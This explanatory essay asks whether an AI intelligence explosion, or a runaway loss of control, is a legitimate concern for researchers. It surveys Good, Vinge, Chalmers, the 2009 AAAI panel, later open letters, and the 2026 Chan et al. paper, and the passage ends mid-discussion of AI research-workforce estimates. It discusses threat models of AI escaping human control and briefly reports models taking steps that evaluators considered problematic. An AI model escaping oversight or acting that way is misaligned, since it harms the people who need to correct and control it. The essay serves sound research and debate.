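# Whether the Singularity or Runaway Information Technology Is a Legitimate Concern for AI Researchers

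## What the singularity and runaway technology mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, the trigger is artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines can design machines, each improvement helps to produce the next, and progress may become too fast for the people who started it to keep up. The idea is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". It has since become more mainstream in computer science. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI might soon set off such an acceleration.

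The debate uses a few terms from present-day AI. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. During training, developers feed the model large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts billions of its numerical settings to improve its outputs. One full round of this is a training run, which for the most capable models can take three months or more on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing hardware and processing time used to develop and run AI systems. An agent is a model with tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a way to execute code, that let it work through a long task step by step with little supervision.

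Together, these form a loop in which agents write the code and run the experiments for the next training run, which produces a better model, which makes better agents. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to cover any case from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. So showing that AI helps to build better AI does not by itself show how fast AI will improve.

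### Three ideas with one name

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, which lies behind an event horizon that no outside observer can see past. Writers on technology have borrowed both images, which has muddled the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained about this on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and separated three schools of thought: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

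Accelerating change is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's school of thought. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, saw this as one case of a wider pattern. People use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, successful technologies attract more resources, and when one method reaches its limits another takes over. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and he expected a sixth. He estimated that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil's singularity is the period when the curve of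 progress is so steep that it looks vertical to people as they are now.

In the event horizon view of the singularity, the future becomes impossible to predict beyond some point, and the speed of technological change matters only as a cause. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Later authors often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its modern form. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, believed von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essential change was the arrival of minds greater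 than human ones, whether through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. After that, he argued, existing models of the world would stop working. He wrote that science-fiction writers had already run into an opaque wall across the future, because they could not write the thoughts of characters cleverer than themselves. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

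The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism known as the intelligence explosion. His early sketch (1962) starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, builders could perhaps reach the level of a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell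 us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Recent authors have made Good's notion easier to measure. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition doesn't require a machine to surpass every human at everything, and it leaves open which part of the technology feeds back on itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip design and chip manufacture. Recent discussion concentrates on software because improved software can be used almost at once, while it may take years before a factory can make improved chips.

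The mild forms of the three ideas support each other. Technology does speed up its own progress, smarter-than-human minds would make the future strange, and intelligence can be used to create intelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong forms tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends Moore's law to the year 2099 to date future inventions assumes that the future stays predictable after machines outthink people, which contradicts the event-horizon view. They also assume that progress keeps to its old curve after the minds doing the research have become much faster, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. Evidence for one sense of "singularity" may therefore count against another. A long, smooth record of improving chips is good support for Kurzweil's curve but little evidence about whether machines will ever enter the loop of self-improvement that Good described.

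### Why exponential growth is not yet a runaway

Exponential growth can take people by surprise even though its doubling time is constant. Kurzweil (2005) illustrates this in *The Singularity Is Near* with a parable about a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when the pads cover less than one per cent of the water. A few weeks and seven doublings later, they have covered the whole lake and killed his fish.

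In a runaway, growth shortens its own doubling time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, published a toy model of this in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and suppose that digital researchers running on those same computers do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Compare this with a technology that goes on doubling every two years:

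| Improvement over the start | Years needed, constant doubling time | Years needed, doubling time that halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 4 | 3 |
| 8 times | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 times | 20 | 3.996 |

The two columns are identical for the first two years. The steady technology takes twenty years to complete its tenth doubling, while the runaway technology completes its tenth less than two days before the end of year four. In theory, the runaway technology would complete infinitely many more doublings before that year ends.

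Real computers could not do this, since chips take time to make and experiments take time to run. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes in a literal infinity; they expect such a model to fit for a while and then fail. Kurzweil wrote in both works that growth rates would remain finite. By his count, computer speed for a given price doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. This growth falls between the two columns because it is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical line. The practical dispute is over how far and for how long doubling times can shrink.

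Feedback does not by itself mean that growth will run away. Savings at five per cent compound interest keep doubling about every fourteen years. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, and under Moore's law the result was also steady doubling. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work of making its successor it could take over. A chip-design tool speeds up one part of a job that people otherwise do, while a system that replaces researchers on more and more of their tasks speeds up a growing share of the whole job.

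### Four claims that often travel together

Talk of the singularity tends to run the following claims into one:

1. AI comes to surpass people at most intellectual work.
2. It then improves very fast, through an intelligence explosion.
3. People lose control, in the sense that they can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that act against their interests.
4. The result is a catastrophe, at the extreme an existential one: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

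One can accept the first claim and reject the rest. AI could outdo people and still improve at a modest pace, because better AI becomes harder and harder to find. Chan and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, allow that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology as a whole very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Good accepted the first two claims and made the third depend on a proviso. His 1965 paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine. Without that opening, which quotations usually omit and Gizmodo restored, the paper can read as an alarm. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control", but he still expected a good outcome, in which most people merge with their machines and superhuman intelligences serve those who stay purely biological. Vinge feared that all four claims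 might come true, and named physical extinction as one possibility.

People who differ moderately on each of the four claims can differ greatly on the chance that all four are true. Suppose, for illustration, that one person thinks each claim 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it. The chance of all four is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Someone who puts each at 30 per cent arrives at less than 1 per cent. This calculation covers only one route to disaster, so refuting the case for a runaway would not show that AI is safe. AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen, or escape human control, without an explosion first. In Chan and colleagues' view, an explosion would bring such risks forward and leave less time to prepare for them.

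### What would make the concern legitimate

People can find a possibility fascinating without being obliged to work on it. The concern is legitimate for AI researchers if it passes four tests.

To be a legitimate concern, a runaway has to be likely enough. Its probability can be below 50%, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, but it has to be higher than the mere lack of a proof of impossibility would establish.

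The harm has to be grave enough to justify concern. Several hectic years followed by a hard adjustment would be a large problem for governments and employers, but a permanent loss of control would be far worse. A sufficiently grave harm can justify concern despite some doubt about its likelihood. Chan and colleagues argue this way, conceding that they are very uncertain whether an explosion will come but calling for attention because of the stakes. However, anyone can imagine a disaster of unlimited size and attach a tiny probability to it, so the likelihood needs some evidence of its own.

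Researchers also have to be able to affect the outcome. Vinge was pessimistic about this. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because automation brings such advantages that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. On that view, worry would be reasonable but nearly useless, although he noted that people still set the initial conditions. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues directs its recommendations at policymakers, but researchers may still have influence. Much of the information those policymakers lack, such as how much of AI research machines already do, exists only inside the companies where many researchers work.

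Finally, the concern has to merit attention alongside other risks, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and the harms AI does today. The question is whether the next hour of work or the next research grant should go to it. Even if a risk is real, grave and possible to influence, an additional researcher may do more good elsewhere if many people already work on it or if nobody knows what to do about it.

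The main camps disagree on different questions. One group, including Chan and colleagues, holds that an intelligence explosion could come within years and that preparation has to start before it does. Optimists in Kurzweil's tradition expect the acceleration and mostly look forward to it. Sceptics about speed think that diminishing returns, scarce compute or physical limits will keep progress slow enough for people to follow. Others accept that progress may be fast but expect people to keep control of AI systems, as they mostly have with earlier powerful technologies. Some critics worry less about whether a runaway is possible than about discussion of it displacing work on the harm AI is already doing to people.

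## What AI researchers have said together since 2009

AI researchers first took up the intelligence explosion collectively in 2008. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft computer scientist who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel to study what AI might do to society in the long run. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, and asked for a report on "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about such futures. The panel was mostly doubtful. Seventeen years later, Horvitz and another member signed the warning by Chan and colleagues.

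### The sceptical panel of 2009

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel had 25 members, including the two chairs, the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a driverless car that won a desert race in 2005. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, then a new way of altering genes. The chairs liked the association but thought the parallel was limited. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) pointed out that the biologists had met amid a moratorium on fast-moving work, whereas AI scientists openly called their progress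 somewhat disappointing.

The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester's group covered the pace of AI, public concerns about it, and how to control it. AAAI had asked Milind Tambe's group to study the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but the group's findings in the interim report all concern shorter-term problems, including privacy, ways for people and machines to hand work back and forth, and the chance that criminals or hostile governments would one day use AI in malware that learns about its victims. David Waltz's group covered legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage and how people respond to machines that imitate feelings.

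The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about the singularity, an intelligence explosion, and any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested that the profession tell outsiders how unlikely these outcomes were, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer problems. Yet the panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to limit surprises. Some members asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible kinds, which would help technical work establish how likely each was. If an intelligence explosion still had to be defined before anyone could work out its likelihood, the panel had a weak basis for telling the public that one was unlikely.

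The panel may have had good arguments, but it published almost none of them. The interim report recommends sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort but doesn't give it, and the closest it comes to an argument is the remark about slow progress. It also has no count of opinions, so an outsider can't tell how many members dissented. The final report was still to come in August 2009, and AAAI's page on the panel today links only to the interim report, the slides of a briefing and one newspaper article. The press coverage did little to reassure anyone. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a July 2009 *New York Times* story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

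### Why the mood changed

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panelists had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside the field and struck them as alarmist. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

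His main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years of trying. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Selman noted that even Thrun's car had driven "blind". Once systems could see and hear, researchers could use many of the older methods. He also pointed to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Hardly anyone had predicted its success, and many researchers had given up on neural networks. Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing on an unprecedented scale.

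Selman's account explains why human-level AI looked nearer than before. It contains very little about machines that improve machines, so it gave researchers no new reason to think that human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion. But it weakens the reassurance of 2009. The only visible basis for that reassurance was the field's slow progress, and researchers had just failed to foresee the field's biggest advance.

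Despite the new mood, researchers still did not agree on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could reduce the danger by physically containing their experiments and banning some of them. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but he saw little hope of restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred building safeguards into the systems, either provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules to monitor them as they ran.

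The first large open letter took a position that nearly everyone could accept. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it in January 2015. Thousands of people signed, including Horvitz, Selman, Hinton, Bengio and Thomas Dietterich, another member of the 2009 panel and by then president of AAAI. The signatories called for more research to make AI robust and beneficial, and stated their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They gave no estimate of the danger, and the accompanying research agenda quoted at length both the 2009 panel's scepticism and its request for further work. A researcher who still shared the panel's doubts could therefore sign.

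Dietterich and Horvitz still shared those doubts. In "Rise of Concerns about AI", published in *Communications of the ACM* later in 2015, they gave the kind of reason that the interim report had left out. They argued that runaway self-improvement conflicts with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much work any algorithm must do to solve a problem. They accepted that systems that redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in ability. They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating every route to a loss of control, even if the risk seemed very small and remote. But they put more weight on nearer-term problems such as software errors, cyberattacks and systems that take instructions too literally.

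### The 2016 dispute over what experts believe

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, was also on the 2009 panel, although he did not go to Asilomar. In 2016 he objected to the press coverage of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about the danger from machines far cleverer than people. Bostrom had used surveys of AI researchers to estimate the likely date of human-level AI, and Etzioni wanted to run his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent Etzioni's survey to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for significant contributions, usually sustained over a decade or more.

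AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the poll's single question. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked the fellows when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, answered.

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
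| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result that September in *MIT Technology Review*, with a headline that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 74 of the 80 respondents as agreeing with him.

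One of the 74, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, was in fact worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected first that Etzioni had asked researchers for a date, not whether they saw a threat. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad on balance or catastrophic.

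Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two sets of dates disagreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought the chance of human-level AI would not reach 50% for more than 25 years, and Bostrom thought even they gave too little weight to late dates. His argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni had complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, and they replied that nuclear engineers can study meltdowns without denying that electricity is useful. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive at the time, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

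Dafoe and Russell were right on their main point, that a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is not an opinion about its danger. Russell's own answer to the poll shows that a worried person could choose the same option as an unworried one. Their suggestion that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence inevitable is weaker, because the poll had no "don't know" option and 113 fellows never replied. The Rutherford story shows that a great scientist can be wrong about what is possible, but not how often this happens. Dafoe was not wholly neutral either, since FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, announced the reply as the work of one of its research associates.

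*MIT Technology Review* printed a response from Etzioni below the article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted the apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and maintained that claims about AI risk need data. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

Many others took his side. Also in September 2016, a panel of 17 experts published a report for AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University. Peter Stone chaired the panel, and five of its members, including him and Etzioni, had sat on the AAAI panel of 2009. The 2016 panel wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots" on the horizon and that such a thing was probably not even possible. Russell later expressed surprise, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent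 AI. They're Wrong*, that AI researchers themselves now called such machines impossible.

### From principles to calls for a halt

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers back to Asilomar, where they discussed a long list of proposed principles. The organisers kept only the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One, on recursive self-improvement, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number. Another warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's capabilities, since there is no consensus on them. The participants did not predict a runaway, but they wanted rules in case someone tried to build one, whereas the 2009 panel had wanted to tell the public that a runaway was unlikely.

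The next change followed the arrival of chatbots that could write essays and computer programs. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Russell, but no leading company paused. Two weeks after the letter appeared, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz, published their own. They wrote about errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs, and did not ask for a pause.

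Hinton had not signed the pause letter, but in May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. At the end of that month he signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed too, as did many people from outside research. CryptoCraft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists the heads of leading AI firms, a Californian congressman and a former president of Estonia among the signatories. The statement gives no date or mechanism for extinction and does not mention self-improvement.

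In October 2025 some of the same people went further than a pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, in another statement from the Future of Life Institute. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

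The profession's apparent move from reassurance to alarm over these sixteen years is partly due to a change in who wrote the statements. AAAI, which represents the field as a whole, set up the 2009 panel. Organisations founded to reduce large risks drafted most of the later statements, chose the wording and invited the first signatories. AAAI's own leaders took a far milder tone in their joint statement in 2023.

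Lists of names can also mislead. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) answered someone else's list of unworried experts with a list of prominent worried ones, then argued that competing lists make the matter look like a more ordinary controversy than it is. A handful of names is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried, but a list can't show what share of researchers are worried, because nobody counts the people who read a statement and decline to sign. Missing names are also hard to interpret. Hinton didn't sign the letter of March 2023, for example, but within weeks it was clear that he was worried. People can also sign the same statement for different reasons, especially if it is short and vague.

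### The warning of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, represents a greater commitment by its 22 authors because it makes a detailed argument, with stated uncertainties, about the intelligence explosion specifically. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy at the University of Cambridge published the paper, and the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

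Three of them have senior roles at companies that build or sell AI: Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Horvitz is now Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Dawn Song of Berkeley is also a vice-president of AI research at Meta, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Stan. The academics include Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Only about half of the 22 are computer scientists. Others work in law, economics, philosophy or public policy, and several belong to organisations that specialise in the risks of advanced AI.

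Two of the authors, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, had sat on the AAAI panel and gone to Asilomar in February 2009. Their names are more informative than those of people who have warned for years, because the panel had looked into the same possibility and mostly doubted it. Even so, one should be careful about calling them converts. The interim report gives the panel's overall view, not each member's, so McIlraith may have been among the less sceptical in 2009. Horvitz was still doubtful in 2015. The new paper does not mention the panel or explain what changed for either of them.

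New evidence may be enough to explain the change. In 2009 AI researchers thought their field was moving slowly, and they had no automated research to measure. By 2026 Chan and colleagues could cite company figures on how much of the work of building AI systems was being done by AI. Someone could have applied the same standards to the evidence in both years and thought an explosion improbable in 2009 but possible in 2026. The paper is also not a straight reversal, since Chan and colleagues remain very uncertain whether an explosion will come.

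Seven of the new paper's 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Song and McIlraith, had already co-written "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a May 2024 article in *Science* with 25 authors. Of the 25 members of the 2009 panel, 23 are not listed on the new paper, but that alone is not evidence of their views. Those views can be hard to classify. Dietterich, for example, is among the many contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Chan and colleagues cite on the danger of losing control. But in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected to a survey that asked researchers for the probability of human extinction, because he thought the question promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

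Newspapers and websites mostly treated the paper as a warning from famous people. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) gave some space to the paper's caveats. It also discussed the paper alongside recent news that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The timing probably helped the paper get attention. On 3 October Hinton posted his own explanation on X. *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First Paper on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Dong Jing, 2026) reported the post for Chinese readers. Hinton wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

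The next day the French newspaper *Libération* published an interview with Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that no step in Hinton's argument for it is credible. He was less critical of Bengio, who he said at least does practical work on safety. He thinks AI companies that call for regulation want attention and an excuse to give shareholders when they miss their targets.

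That suspicion has some force against Pachocki and Clark, whose employers gain if people believe their products are that powerful, but much less against Barto or McIlraith, who work at universities. Chan and colleagues' summary for policymakers also lists requests that AI companies might not welcome, including auditors stationed inside the companies and a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Jordan regards such appeals as theatre by companies that want "total control" over how governments regulate them.

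## The case that the concern is legitimate

Michael I. Jordan said that no step in Hinton's argument is credible, so it is worth taking the steps one at a time. They go back to Good's paper of 1965, where the reasoning takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. It could therefore design better machines than people can.
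3. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could do the same, and so could its successors, so intelligence would explode.

Good left the third line unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity* (2010). People may never build such a machine, but if they do, one round of improvement follows naturally. The problem is the last line, where Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine might build a much better successor that can improve on itself only slightly. Good also compared the machine with any one person, but designing a modern chip or AI model takes thousands of people. A machine could be better than any single engineer and still not outdo a whole company of them, unless someone ran many copies of it.

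### The argument in premises

Chalmers thought that academics had neglected the idea of a singularity, perhaps because it sounded speculative. He set out the argument in premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. This timeline was more cautious than Good's or Vinge's.

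Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a lack of interest or a government ban. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because counting anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater would make his claim trivially true.

Chalmers gave two main arguments that human-level AI will arrive. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument gives a date, but Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

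The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because, as he noted, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because a more exact simulation of a brain doesn't become more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI models, is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. An opponent could reject this step by saying that people are already near the ceiling of possible intelligence, or that the most intelligent thing they can build happens to be exactly as intelligent as they are, but either would be quite a coincidence.

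The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines keep improving but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designers.

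Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the gap in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This comparison is weak evidence for a general law. It suggests that a little more ability can lead to far better inventions, but Turing did not design anything better at designing than he was. A stronger point is that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and only for enough generations to get far beyond people.

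Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, which some researchers doubt it is. The argument needs only an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. If that ability grows explosively, any abilities that increase with it will too. But machines might become superb programmers without getting much better at science, diplomacy or war, and he considered it an open question how closely such abilities are linked.

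He expected the most likely obstacles to be motivational, since people or the machines themselves might choose not to build successors. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such machines, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

### A workforce that enlarges itself

Chan and colleagues frame the argument in terms of the amount of research labour, which is easier to measure than intelligence. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge a company's effective workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further.

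The research workforce can grow through gains in AI's capability or its efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output per unit of compute on the tasks that AI has taken over. Efficiency gains work like population growth, because they let the same chips run more machine researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at their present pace would enlarge the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. By their account, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. More recently, the research group Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a summary of a September 2026 report in its *Economic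 impact of AI*. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes a little under two years. Some of the fall in cost comes from better chips, however, so software alone would take longer.

Chan and colleagues define software to include data, algorithms, code and the way a company runs its research. Software improvements feed back into AI research faster than hardware improvements because a company that finds a more efficient way to run its AI model can use it on the chips it already has, without waiting for new ones to be made. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, pointed out that a shortage of chips would then not prevent a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Rules that apply only above a set amount of training compute would also soon be out of date. Some software gains are slower because a wholly new model still needs months of training.

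Chan and colleagues also think AI may take over AI research before most other work. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, so AI doesn't need robots to do it. Many results have a clear score, such as how fast a program runs, so AI can make a change and measure whether it helped. AI companies know this work better than any other and have more data on it, and a company that automates it gains a large advantage over its rivals. These are good reasons to expect AI to take over the parts of the job that have a score, but weaker reasons to expect the same for parts such as deciding which problem is worth a year's effort, because it may take years to find out whether the decision was right.

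### Millions of researchers from one company's chips

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

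The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and estimated the equivalent of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The result depends heavily on what one takes a person's working day to be worth:

| Yardstick for one person's work | Amount | Equivalent workers |
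|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Tokens a model uses on AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |
| Tokens a model uses on software tasks (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain, an older method (Epoch AI) | a million billion operations a second | about 100,000 |

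Even the lowest figure is about ten times the total staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 10,000 people. But the estimate is about a future system. The benchmark measures how many tokens today's models use in a day, and using that many tokens may not produce a day's worth of expert work.

The assumption about running costs is the most likely to fail. Recent models do better when they use more compute on each problem, so the first system to match experts at everything may be very expensive to run. Eth and Davidson considered a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. If expert-level AI cost a thousand times as much to run as today's models, the estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 20,000, and the low estimate of 2 million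 would fall to 2,000. Eth and Davidson reply that such a handicap would not last, because efficiency keeps improving. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, they would fall a thousandfold in less than three years.

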